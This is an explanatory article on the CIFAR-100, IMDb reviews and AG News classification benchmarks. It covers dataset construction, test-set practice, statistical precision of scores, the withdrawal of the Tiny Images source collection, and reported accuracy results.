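# CIFAR-100, IMDb reviews and AG News as benchmark datasets for classification

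## How a shared dataset is used to score a classifier

CIFAR-100, the IMDb review dataset and AG News are public collections of labelled examples that researchers use to test classifiers. A classifier is a program that takes one item, such as a photograph or a piece of text, and assigns it to one class from a fixed list. A collection serves as a benchmark dataset when many research groups score their models on it and compare the results.

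Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto published CIFAR-100 in 2009. Maas, Daly and colleagues introduced the IMDb reviews in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (2011). The version of AG News used today comes from Zhang, Zhao and LeCun's *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015).

| Dataset | Year | Content | Classes | Training examples | Test examples |
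|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2009 | Small colour photographs | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| IMDb reviews | 2011 | Film reviews | 2 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| AG News | 2015 | Titles and descriptions of news items | 4 | 120,000 | 7,600 |

A CIFAR-100 photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. It uses these to compute a score for each of the 100 classes on Krizhevsky's list and predicts the class with the highest score. If the photograph shows a dolphin, only "dolphin" is correct, and "whale" and "tractor" count equally as mistakes.

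In the IMDb dataset, the input is the text of a film review, and the class is either positive or negative. The test review in 200_8.txt comes from a user who gave the film 8 stars out of 10. Under the rule in the README file of *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, the dataset's formal name, that rating makes the review positive. The classifier receives the text but not the rating. An AG News item is shorter, with only a title and a description. If the item reports a football transfer, the classifier should answer "sports" rather than world news, business, or science and technology.

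An item's label is the class that the dataset records as the right answer. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the label, even if a person looking at the item would choose a different class. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly, and the error rate is the share it gets wrong. A model that gets 9,000 of 10,000 test photographs right has an accuracy of 90% and an error rate of 10%. Some papers report accuracy and others report the error rate, so readers often have to subtract one figure from 100% to compare two results.

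A score also needs a baseline, the score of a simple method that a new one ought to beat. Random guessing, the crudest baseline, gets about 1% right on CIFAR-100, 25% on AG News and 50% on the IMDb reviews. Better baselines can be hard to beat. Zhang and colleagues counted the 500,000 most frequent word sequences in the AG News training items, gave less weight to sequences that appear in many items, and fed the counts to a simple linear classifier. Its error rate was 7.64%, and the best of the 17 neural networks in the same comparison did worse, at 8.55%.

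### Why the test set stays apart

Researchers divide a dataset into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, on which they score it. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems on how the field came to rely on this division, gives the rule as "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set." The test set must be separate because a program that stored every training photograph with its label would score 100% on those photographs but have no basis for classifying any others. This is a practical worry, because many modern neural networks can easily memorise their training data, as Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) point out in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*.

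According to lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the error rate on a test set is the best estimate of the error rate on further examples, provided that the test examples are independent of the model. Researchers can break that condition without training on any test examples. They must choose settings for every model, such as how large a step the training procedure takes at each correction. If they try fifty combinations, score each on the test set and report the best, that combination will be partly good and partly lucky on those particular examples. Hardt (2015) explained in *The reusable holdout*, a post for Google, that the dependency begins as soon as a team changes its model in response to a test score. After that, the score can keep rising while the model's true performance stays the same.

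The usual remedy is a validation set, a third group of examples on which researchers compare settings, so that they need the test set only for the final score. None of the three datasets comes with one. The catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, offers CIFAR-100 as a training set and a test set only. Its entry for the IMDb reviews adds 50,000 unlabelled reviews but no validation set, and its entry for AG News has no validation set either. Researchers therefore set aside part of the training set. Foret and colleagues held back 10% of it to choose among six values of one setting. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested a grid of 56 combinations of settings on held-back images, then trained again on the whole training set before scoring. The public files don't enforce this practice, so readers have to trust that a group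 followed it.

When every group tests on the same public split, a gap between two scores cannot be due to one group having drawn easier pictures. A shared split also lets a new paper compare its results with earlier ones. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) follows the testing protocol of earlier work on the same family of training methods, so it can report gains of 1.34 to 1.49 percentage points on CIFAR-100 over the method it modifies. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new algorithm largely depends on whether it beats the best earlier score on a relevant benchmark.

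In statistical theory, the test set should be kept secret, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet, according to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The drawback is that each group then designs its next model knowing which earlier models did well on the same test examples.

### Three ways of getting a score

A network trained from scratch starts with random weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) and learns only from the benchmark's own training set. Foret and colleagues reached an error rate of 10.3% on CIFAR-100 this way (89.7% accuracy) and called it a record "without the use of additional data".

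Fine-tuning takes a pretrained model, which has already learned from other, usually much larger data, and trains it further on the benchmark's training set. For photographs, the other data is often ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures. Kornblith and colleagues compared fine-tuning with training from scratch on the same network designs. ResNet-50, a widely used design, scored 78.6% on CIFAR-100 from scratch and 84.5% after fine-tuning. When they froze the pretrained network and trained only a simple classifier on top of it, the score was 76.0%, lower than training from scratch, so the label "pretrained" alone is not enough to interpret a score. The gain from pretraining also varies. In *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026), a smaller network of the same family improved only from 83.44% to 85.84% on CIFAR-10, a related dataset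 with ten classes.

Zero-shot classification does not use the benchmark's training set. For photographs, it requires a model that turns both pictures and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture's numbers are close to those of text that describes it. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) describes how the researcher converts the picture and a short text for each class name, then takes the class whose text is closest to the picture. OpenAI's CLIP is the best-known model of this kind. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 41.6% for a version built on ResNet-50 to 77.9% for a much larger one. For text, the researcher usually gives a language model the review or news item with the possible classes and takes its answer as the prediction.

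A zero-shot score therefore depends on choices that have little to do with recognising what an image or text contains. In *Topological Alignment of Shared Vision-Language Embedding Space* (2025), one CLIP model scores 60.67% on the same CIFAR-100 images with English class names, 40.11% with French and 2.21% with Korean. The score also depends on how the label is read from the model's output. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) counts it as an error when a model adds an explanation to its label, which some open models did in up to 10% of cases.

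*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a more extreme example. On AG News, the macro-F1 of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters ranges from 10.0 to 58.5 depending on how the researchers convert its probabilities or its written output into a topic. Macro-F1 combines, for each class, the share of its items that the model finds and the share of the model's picks for that class that are right, then averages the results over the classes. Since the four topics are equally common, a program that always gave the same topic would score 10.0.

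Scores from different procedures do not belong in one ranking, because they measure different things. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports scores between 88.6% and 89.8%, depending on the training method, for ViT-B/16, a standard image model design, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. CLIP's ViT-B/16 gets 68.7% zero-shot, and a similar model, SigLIP, gets 72.2% in *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026). The fine-tuned model had 50,000 labelled examples of exactly this task and the other two had none, so the gap of roughly twenty points does not mean that CLIP and SigLIP are that much worse at recognising things.

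Near-equal scores can be just as misleading. The large CLIP scores 77.9% and ResNet-50 trained from scratch scores 78.6%, but ResNet-50 was trained on 50,000 pictures and CLIP on a vast collection of captioned images. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own table of zero-shot CLIP and conventionally trained networks, which compares two whole systems and so cannot isolate what the network design contributes.

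A model trained on labelled examples learns, in part, the habits of the people who labelled them. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) tested models on sorting attacks by type. On bombings, the best zero-shot model had an F1 of 0.95 and the best fine-tuned one 0.96. On the category "Unknown", the zero-shot models scored between 0.03 and 0.09, while the two fine-tuned models scored 0.65 and 0.61. A model can't infer from the word "unknown" when human coders gave up on a case. AG News probably has borderline cases too, such as a software company's quarterly results, which could count as business or technology. A model can learn which label to use from the 120,000 labelled items, but without them it can only guess.

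The gap between zero-shot use and fine-tuning is now small on some text tasks. Across ten test sets for recognising emotions, *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reports that the three leading zero-shot systems scored 0 to 2.6 macro-F1 points below models fine-tuned on the matching data, under nearly every way of averaging. The small gap makes it more tempting to mix the two kinds of score, but no fairer. Outsiders often cannot tell how much material resembling the test was in a large pretrained model's training data. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them, so that all are equally prepared. Before comparing their fine-tuned networks with ones trained from scratch, Kornblith and colleagues removed the test photographs that also occur in ImageNet.

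### How precise a score is

Even a properly obtained accuracy is an estimate. The 10,000 test photographs are one sample from all those that could have been in the test set, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. Suppose the model's true accuracy is p. Each test photograph then works like the toss of a weighted coin, which comes up "right" with probability p. One toss has a variance of p(1−p), and the average of n independent tosses has a variance of p(1−p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in the score:

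SE = √( p(1−p) / n )

Because the true accuracy is unknown, researchers use the observed accuracy, p, to estimate the standard error. For an accuracy of 90% on 10,000 images, p(1−p) is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Dividing by 10,000 gives 0.000009, and the square root is 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, in this case from 89.4% to 90.6%. At the same accuracy, the standard error would be 0.34 points on the smaller AG News test set and 0.19 points on the larger IMDb test set.

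If two models both score around 90% and their scores are treated as independent, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.42 points, so a lead of less than about 0.8 points could easily be chance. But models scored on the same photographs tend to get the same hard ones wrong, and this shared variation cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the formula in Miller gives a standard error of 0.3 points for the difference, which lowers the threshold to about 0.6. This calculation requires knowing how far the two models' mistakes coincide, which can't be worked out from a table of accuracies alone.

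The simple formula can also understate the uncertainty. It assumes that examples are independent, but the IMDb dataset allows up to 30 reviews of the same film, and their ratings tend to be correlated. If a model's mistakes also cluster by film, the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. The size of the difference is hard to predict, but on one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. The formula also applies to only one trained model. Training the same network again from different random weights gives a somewhat different score, so Foret and colleagues trained each of their networks five times and reported the average.

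This matters most when the leading scores are close together. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and the differences between them are too small to measure reliably.

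## CIFAR-100: small photographs in 100 classes

CIFAR-100 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, divided equally among 100 classes. Each class has 500 training photographs and 100 test photographs, so one test photograph accounts for one percentage point of a model's accuracy on its class and 0.01 points of its overall accuracy. The dataset is named after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funded the work.

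Each photograph has two labels. The "fine" label is the class, such as "dolphin", and the "coarse" label is the superclass, a group of five related classes. A paper that reports a single accuracy for CIFAR-100 normally means accuracy on the fine labels. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, a web page that covers both collections, names all 20 groups and their classes. The table starts with the animals:

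| Superclass | Classes |
|---|---|
| Small mammals | mouse, shrew, hamster, squirrel, rabbit |
| Medium-sized mammals | skunk, possum, raccoon, porcupine, fox |
| Large carnivores | wolf, leopard, tiger, lion, bear |
| Large omnivores and herbivores | kangaroo, chimpanzee, cattle, camel, elephant |
| Aquatic mammals | otter, beaver, seal, dolphin, whale |
| Reptiles | lizard, snake, turtle, crocodile, dinosaur |
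| Fish | trout, flatfish, aquarium fish, ray, shark |
| Insects | caterpillar, butterfly, bee, beetle, cockroach |
| Non-insect invertebrates | worm, snail, spider, crab, lobster |
| People | baby, girl, boy, woman, man |
| Trees | oak, maple, willow, pine, palm |
| Flowers | roses, tulips, poppies, orchids, sunflowers |
| Fruit and vegetables | apples, pears, oranges, sweet peppers, mushrooms |
| Food containers | cups, bowls, plates, bottles, cans |
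| Household furniture | table, chair, couch, bed, wardrobe |
| Household electrical devices | lamp, clock, telephone, television, computer keyboard |
| Vehicles 1 | bicycle, motorcycle, pickup truck, bus, train |
| Vehicles 2 | tractor, lawn-mower, streetcar, tank, rocket |
| Large natural outdoor scenes | sea, plain, forest, mountain, cloud |
| Large man-made outdoor things | road, bridge, house, castle, skyscraper |

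The groups are only loosely scientific, as Krizhevsky concedes below the list: "Yes, I know mushrooms aren't really fruit or vegetables, and bears aren't really carnivores."

Some class names also vary between documents, which matters only for zero-shot scores. Krizhevsky's *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (2009), the technical report that introduced the dataset, lists "aquarium fish" as "ordinary fish", with a note that the class excludes trout, flatfish and salmon. It also lists "cups" as "cups, mugs, glasses".

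### Which classes are hard to tell apart

Krizhevsky designed the superclasses so that classes within a group would be harder to distinguish than classes from different groups. Among the trees, for example, a palm has an unusual outline, but maple, oak and willow differ mainly in their leaves and the way their branches hang, and little of that detail is visible at 32 by 32 pixels. The classes for people also overlap. No clear age separates "baby" from "boy" or "girl", and a baby boy fits two of these classes, but each image has only one label. Some classes in the same superclass look very different, however, such as "rocket" and "lawn-mower" in "vehicles 2".

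The 2009 report has no CIFAR-100 results to show how large these differences are, because the team had only just finished the dataset. In its CIFAR-10 results, one of Krizhevsky's classifiers often mistook cats for dogs but seldom mistook animals for vehicles, though it occasionally classified a bird as an aeroplane. If CIFAR-100 follows the same pattern, a model with 90% overall accuracy could be almost perfect on oranges and still get many willows wrong.

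CIFAR-100 is also harder because each class has fewer examples. Both datasets have 50,000 training photographs, or 5,000 per class in CIFAR-10 and 500 per class in CIFAR-100. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler trained the same network design on each dataset and got error rates of 3.89% on CIFAR-10 and 18.95% on CIFAR-100. That comparison can't separate the effect of fewer examples from that of more classes that resemble each other.

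### From web searches to labelled photographs

In 2009, Krizhevsky mainly wanted to train models to learn the patterns in natural images without labels. For this he used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that colleagues at MIT and New York University had assembled over six months. They searched for every non-abstract English noun in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, using search engines including Google, Flickr and Altavista. They kept roughly the first 3,000 results for each word, removed perfect duplicates and mostly white pictures, and shrank the rest to 32 by 32 pixels.

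Each picture came with the search word that had found it, but Krizhevsky called these labels extremely unreliable. He needed better ones to test whether the patterns his models had learned helped with recognising objects. With Vinod Nair's help, he paid students to check part of the collection. The report describes the procedure for CIFAR-10:

1. Each student received one class and looked through all the pictures found with that word. A single word gave only about 3,000 pictures, so the student also looked through those found with narrower terms in WordNet. For "ship", these included "cargo ship", "ocean liner" and "frigate".
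2. The student rejected every picture that did not belong to the class.
3. Krizhevsky and Nair checked every label that the students submitted.
4. They removed repeated pictures by comparing pixel values, with a threshold loose enough to catch the same photograph saved twice as a JPEG file.
5. They divided the remaining pictures at random into a training set and a test set.

The students worked from a written instruction sheet. Its main test was whether they would be quite likely to use the class name if asked to name the main object in a single basic word. They were to reject line drawings, cartoons and pictures with several equally prominent objects, even if all the objects belonged to the class. Unusual viewpoints, partly hidden objects and cluttered backgrounds were welcome. Wrongly including a picture counted as a worse mistake than wrongly leaving one out. The students earned an hourly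 wage, so they had no reason to hurry.

These rules make the dataset an easier test than a random sample of web pictures, because the students threw out doubtful cases. The students also knew which class they were checking. It is easier to accept a blurred tree as a maple than to name it without a hint, and this may have caused some of the dataset's label errors.

The report describes the method for CIFAR-100 only as "identical". Barz and Denzler note that Krizhevsky never published separate instructions for it, and their inspection of the pictures suggests that he relaxed some of the rules. CIFAR-100 includes some line drawings and cartoons, as well as pictures with several objects of the same class.

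The report's appendix explains part of this, though not the drawings and cartoons. Where a class has a plural name, such as "orchids" or "bottles", the students were told not to reject pictures showing more than one. They may still have been using the original instruction sheet, since its example of a word with two meanings is "mouse", a class in CIFAR-100 but not in CIFAR-10. Barz and Denzler found exact copies in CIFAR-100 and none in CIFAR-10, so the check for repeated pictures may also have been less thorough for CIFAR-100.

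### Why the source collection was withdrawn

WordNet's nouns include racial slurs and insults for women, and the automated searches included these words too. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) examined the categories in Tiny Images and found photographs of people filed under these terms. Nearly 2,000 pictures were labeled with a racial slur, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. Prabhu and Birhane noted that nobody had audited the collection before, although it was the source of both CIFAR datasets. They also objected to how its creators had gathered the pictures. The creators estimated that 23% of the 79 million pictures had people in them, and Prabhu and Birhane counted none collected with consent.

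The creators, Antonio Torralba and Bill Freeman of MIT and Rob Fergus of New York University, took the collection offline at the end of June 2020. The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020) reprints their statement, in which they apologise and blame the automated use of WordNet nouns. They decided against cleaning the collection because it was too large and the pictures were so small that people could have trouble recognising what was in them. They wrote that even a full manual inspection could not guarantee the removal of every offensive picture. They asked researchers to stop using the collection and delete their copies.

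*Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) adds that the labels were doubtful even apart from the slurs, because no group of people had agreed on them, and that a label can become unacceptable as social norms change.

The statement does not mention CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and Krizhevsky's page still offers both for download. A reasonable argument for treating them differently from their source is that none of the 100 class names in CIFAR-100 is offensive, and people checked all 60,000 of its pictures, which was not practical for the source's 80 million. But the objection about consent applies equally to CIFAR-100. Its superclass "people" contains 3,000 photographs, and the students' checks did not establish whether anyone in them had agreed to be included. An insulting search word could also have brought a picture into the class "woman", because the students also looked through pictures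 found with narrower terms.

The withdrawal of Tiny Images makes scores on CIFAR-100 harder to check. The best way to test whether a model has learned more than one test set is to collect new pictures from the same source. Barz and Denzler did this when they replaced repeated test pictures with others from Tiny Images, as did the researchers who built CIFAR-10.1, a new test set for CIFAR-10. Researchers who respect the creators' request can no longer do this. Krizhevsky's page also has a file that gives each CIFAR-100 picture's position in Tiny Images, but it is of little use without the collection.

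### Scores without outside data

The table shows how accuracy rose for networks trained only on CIFAR-100's training set. The figures for the 2016 and 2018 designs come from a later rerun by Foret and colleagues.

| Year of method | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | Stochastic pooling | 57.5% |
| December 2013 | Network in Network | 64.3% |
| 2015 | Batch-normalised maxout Network in Network | 71.1% |
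| 2016 | Wide residual network | 81.2% |
| 2018 | PyramidNet with ShakeDrop and AutoAugment | 89.4% |
| 2020 | The same network with sharpness-aware minimisation | 89.7% |

The main obstacle in 2013 was memorisation. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a network with three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across a picture and record how strongly each patch matches. After each layer, a pooling step reduces every small region of these responses to one number, usually the largest response or the average. Zeiler and Fergus instead picked one response at random during training, with stronger responses more likely to be picked:

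pᵢ = aᵢ / Σ aₖ

Here aᵢ is one response, pᵢ is the probability of picking it, and the sum covers all responses in the region. In testing, they replaced the random pick with an average weighted by the same probabilities.

When the network kept the largest response, it got 0.17% of the training photographs wrong and 50.90% of the test photographs. Picking a response at random raised the training error to 21.22% but lowered the test error to 42.51%. The best earlier method that Zeiler and Fergus knew of had a test error of 45.17%.

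A month later, *Maxout Networks* (2013) reported an error rate of 38.57%, using units that output the largest of several learned values. The researchers had run out of time to tune the network for CIFAR-100, so they reused most of their CIFAR-10 settings. The error rate was 41.48% before they retrained on the full training set, including the photographs they had held back for validation. The drop of almost three points from adding these examples suggests that 500 photographs per class is not many.

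*Network In Network* (2013) replaced each simple filter with a small neural network and lowered the error rate to 35.68%, again using settings from CIFAR-10. *Batch-normalized Maxout Network in Network* (November 2015) combined these small networks with maxout and batch normalisation, and had an error rate of 28.86%. Batch normalisation keeps the values inside a network on a steady scale during training.

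These early results come from networks trained without data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of the photographs, such as mirrored or shifted ones. Augmentation adds no outside data, but it can lower the error rate considerably. On CIFAR-10, Krizhevsky's page reports 18% error for a convolutional network without augmentation and 11% with it. The later networks in the table all used augmentation, so better network design does not account for all of the rise from 71.1% to 81.2%.

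In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. A wide residual network has fewer layers with many more filters in each. When Barz and Denzler retrained both kinds, a narrow network with 110 layers reached 73.95% accuracy and a wide one with 28 layers reached 81.05%. The wide network's result is also easy to reproduce. Foret and colleagues got 81.2%, and OpenCodePapers, a website that collects published scores, lists 81.15% for the original 2016 paper.

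The next gains came from new ways to prevent memorisation. AutoAugment, from 2018, uses an automated search to choose which alterations to apply to the training photographs. ShakeDrop randomly disturbs parts of the network during training. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes how the training procedure adjusts the weights. Ordinary training looks for weights w with a low loss L(w), a measure of how wrong the network is on the training examples. SAM looks for weights that still have a low loss after a small change ε:

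minimise over w: max L(w + ε), for all ε no larger than ρ

At each step, SAM first estimates which small change to the weights would raise the loss most. It then calculates how to reduce the loss at that worse point and applies the correction to the original weights. Each step takes about twice as much computation, so Foret and colleagues also trained the networks without SAM for twice as long and reported the better of those networks' two results.

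In their tests, PyramidNet, a residual network that gets gradually wider, had an error rate of 19.7% with only basic augmentation. AutoAugment alone reduced it to 14.6%, ShakeDrop alone to 14.5% and SAM alone to 14.6%. AutoAugment and ShakeDrop together reduced it to 10.6%, but adding SAM to both lowered it by only another 0.3 points. This is probably because all three techniques address the same weakness, and the first two had already dealt with most of it. On a test set of 10,000 photographs, a gain that small could also be due to chance.

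Accuracy without outside data has improved slowly since then. OpenCodePapers lists 89.90% for a 2021 variant of SAM, only 0.2 points above the 2020 result. *Residual Feature-Reutilization Inception Network for Image Classification* (2024) proposed a new design that reached 87.73% with SAM. This was two points below the 2020 result, but the paper mainly compared its design with networks of similar size.

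### Scores with pretrained models

The record for pretrained models is separate and higher. Before SAM, the best result was 93.51% accuracy, from BiT-L, a large residual network that Google released in 2019. It was pretrained on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of more than 300 million pictures. Foret and colleagues then reached 96.08% by fine-tuning EfficientNet-L2, a model pretrained on ImageNet and on unlabelled pictures from JFT.

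SAM added only 0.15 points to this record, the equivalent of 15 test photographs. Without it, the same model scored 95.93%, which was already 2.4 points better than BiT-L. Most of the improvement came from the model and its pretraining, but these results can't show which of the two mattered more. EfficientNet-B7 reached 92.56% with SAM, but it is both smaller than EfficientNet-L2 and pretrained on ImageNet alone.

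The fine-tuned EfficientNet-L2 makes 392 mistakes on the test set, while the best network that Foret and colleagues trained from scratch makes about 1,030. EfficientNet-L2 was pretrained using JFT-300M, which Prabhu and Birhane criticised because Google had published no proper account of its contents. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the dataset contains any of CIFAR-100's test photographs.

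### The best results of 2025 and 2026

The record of 96.08% dates from October 2020, and it is unclear whether anyone has beaten it. OpenCodePapers still ranks it first. Codesota's *100 classes, 32 pixels, forever contested* (2026), another list of scores, puts the model EVA-02-L first with 97.15%, followed by CoAtNet-7 with 96.38% and ConvNeXt V2-H with 96.17%. It cites no paper for these figures and does not mark them as verified. Its highest verified entry is AIMv2-3B with 94.50%.

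Codesota's list warrants caution for other reasons too. The page says that only three percentage points separate first place from fifteenth, but its table runs from 97.15% to 78.04%. A score of 97% is plausible for a large recent model, but without a paper, readers can't tell what data the model was trained on, how its developers chose the settings or whether they tested it in the usual way. The 2020 result is therefore the highest on either list that has a published method.

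Many recent papers use CIFAR-100 for purposes other than setting a record. For example, *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) tests ways to detect when a classifier is likely to be wrong. These tests required classifiers that make some mistakes, and the paper's fine-tuned ViT-B/16 scored 86.64%. OpenCodePapers lists 94.2% for the same design after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet.

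## IMDb reviews: positive and negative opinions of films

The IMDb dataset contains 50,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database, a website whose users write about films and rate them from 1 to 10 stars. Maas and colleagues at Stanford University used these ratings to label the reviews as positive or negative, so the labels did not need the hand-checking that students did for every label in CIFAR-100. The training set and the test set each contain 12,500 positive and 12,500 negative reviews. The average review is 231 words long, according to Wang and Manning's *Baselines and Bigrams* (2012).

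The labelled reviews follow four rules:

- A review with 4 stars or fewer is negative, and a review with 7 or more is positive. There are no reviews with 5 or 6 stars.
- The two classes are the same size.
- No film has more than 30 reviews.
- No film has reviews in both the training set and the test set.

The 50,000 unlabelled reviews, which researchers can use to train a model on how people write about films, cover every rating. Half have more than 5 stars and half have 5 or fewer, according to the README of *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*.

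### What the rules do

Using star ratings as labels took almost no extra work. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a smaller collection of film reviews, has human labels for 215,154 phrases. Three people judged each phrase, according to *A New Approach for Measuring Sentiment Orientation based on Multi-Dimensional Vector Space* (2018), which makes more than 645,000 judgements. A star rating also comes directly from the reviewer, who knows what they thought of the film. But the rating describes the film and may not match the text. Someone can give a film 8 stars and then write only about its faults, and Maas and colleagues describe no check that text and rating agree. People who later checked the labels disputed some of them.

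Leaving out the middle ratings removes many of the hardest cases. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), which kept them, used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to classify 17,012 app-store reviews as positive, neutral or negative. The results matched the star ratings for 79.3% of the reviews. Most of the mismatches were three-star reviews, which were often written in clearly positive or negative language. A model that scores 95% on the IMDb test set would therefore probably do worse on the full range of reviews on the website. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page describes the labelled reviews as "highly polar", but they include 4- and 7-star reviews, which hardly express strong reactions.

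The dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. This balance makes it unlike most collections of reviews, in which some ratings are much more common than others.

The limit of 30 reviews per film stops a few popular films from dominating the dataset. It also means that the 25,000 test reviews cover at least 834 films.

Using different films for training and testing keeps a model from doing well by learning words that belong to only one film. If most training reviews of *Titanic* were positive, for example, a model could learn that "iceberg" is a sign of a good review. It would then do well on other reviews of *Titanic* without having learned how people express an opinion. A model can still learn that a certain actor's or director's films tend to get bad reviews, since actors and directors work on many films.

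### The smaller dataset it replaced

Researchers had used film reviews for this task since at least 2002, when Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, in *Thumbs up?*, found that standard machine-learning methods beat human-produced baselines. They too took reviews from IMDb and labelled them by the reviewers' ratings. By 2011 the usual test set was 2,000 reviews that Pang and Lee had released in 2004.

Maas and colleagues looked up the film for each of these 2,000 reviews and found that 1,299 shared a film with at least one other review. Of the 406 films with several reviews, 249 had reviews that were all positive or all negative. Researchers normally divided the set at random into ten parts and tested on each part in turn, after training on the other nine. For about half of the reviews in each test part, the training data included a review of the same film with the same label. A classifier could therefore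 improve its score by memorising the names of characters, and the small size of the set made this effect more serious.

The old set of 2,000 reviews was also too small to show modest improvements. Wang and Manning estimated that two scores had to differ by up to 1.5 percentage points on that set, and by up to 0.4 points on the IMDb test set, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Many of the improvements researchers reported at the time were smaller than 1.5 points.

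### One review in a word-count classifier

The simplest classifiers for this task ignore the order of the words. They give each word a weight, add up the weights of the words in a review, and predict "positive" if the total is above zero. Naive Bayes, one such method, takes the weights directly from counts in the training set. In Wang and Manning's version, the weight of word j is

rⱼ = log( (pⱼ / Σp) / (qⱼ / Σq) )

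Here pⱼ is the number of positive training reviews that contain the word, plus 1, and qⱼ is the same for negative reviews. The extra 1 avoids division by zero for words that occur in only one class. Σp and Σq are the totals over all words. A word has a positive weight if it is relatively more common in positive reviews.

As an example, we use an invented review, "A slow start, but a wonderful cast and a moving ending." The counts in the table are also invented and already include the extra 1. To keep the sum short, we assume that Σp and Σq are equal, so they cancel out, and that the words missing from the table are equally common in both classes, so their weights are zero.

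| Word | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 700 | 1,400 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| wonderful | 1,600 | 400 | 4 | +1.39 |
| cast | 2,400 | 2,000 | 1.2 | +0.18 |
| moving | 900 | 450 | 2 | +0.69 |
| ending | 1,500 | 2,000 | 0.75 | −0.29 |

The weights add up to +1.28, so the classifier correctly predicts "positive". Equivalently, multiplying the ratios gives odds of 3.6 to 1 in favour of a positive review.

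The classifier can misclassify a negative review such as "The cast is not wonderful and the ending is never moving." If "not" occurs in 6,000 positive and 7,500 negative reviews, its weight is −0.22, and if "never" is equally common in both, its weight is 0. The total is then +1.75, which gives odds of almost 6 to 1 in favour of "positive" and is higher than the score of the review that really was positive. The word "not" gets only a small weight because people use it in all kinds of reviews, and adding up the weights does not link it to "wonderful".

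Counting pairs of neighbouring words, or bigrams, can fix this. If "not wonderful" and "never moving" are each four times as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, each adds −1.39. The total falls to about −1.0 and the prediction becomes "negative". This only works if the pair occurs often enough in the training set and the two words are next to each other, which they aren't in "not a wonderful cast".

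Irony is harder to classify. In "Wonderful. I slept through the whole thing", the only word with a large weight is "wonderful", which suggests a positive review when the review is negative. Plot summaries cause the opposite mistake in favourable reviews. In "A killer tortures his victims in a terrible prison. I have seen it four times", the grim words describe the story, and the only sign of approval is the second sentence, which contains no approving words.

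Real negative reviews can also contain positive wording. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) includes a negative IMDb review of the film *Volcano*. The warmest phrase in it, "much preferred Dantes Peak", is about a rival volcano film. The reviewer also mentions a "good story", but as something the makers of *Volcano* had lost sight of.

### Scores from 2011 to 2019

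Despite these weaknesses, counting words works well on this dataset. Maas and colleagues trained a support vector machine (SVM) on word counts alone. An SVM adjusts all the weights together to separate the two classes of training reviews. It reached 87.80% accuracy and was the baseline for their own model.

That model represents each of 5,000 common words by a word vector, in this case a list of 50 numbers. One part of the training gives similar vectors to words that occur in the same reviews. This groups words by subject and meaning but largely misses whether they express praise or blame, so a second part uses the star ratings. It predicts from a word's vector φ how likely the word is to come from a positive review:

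p(positive) = σ(ψ·φ + b)

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts ψ and b together with the word vectors, so words that express similar opinions get similar vectors.

The vectors alone scored 87.44%, slightly below the word counts. Combining the two raised the score to 88.33%, and also training on the unlabelled reviews raised it to 88.89%, the best result in the paper. Removing the part of the model that uses the star ratings lowered the 88.33% only to 88.28%, a difference of about a dozen test reviews. Dahl, Adams and Larochelle (2012), in *Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines on Word Observations*, then reached 89.23% with a neural network that learned from five-word sequences, again combined with word counts.

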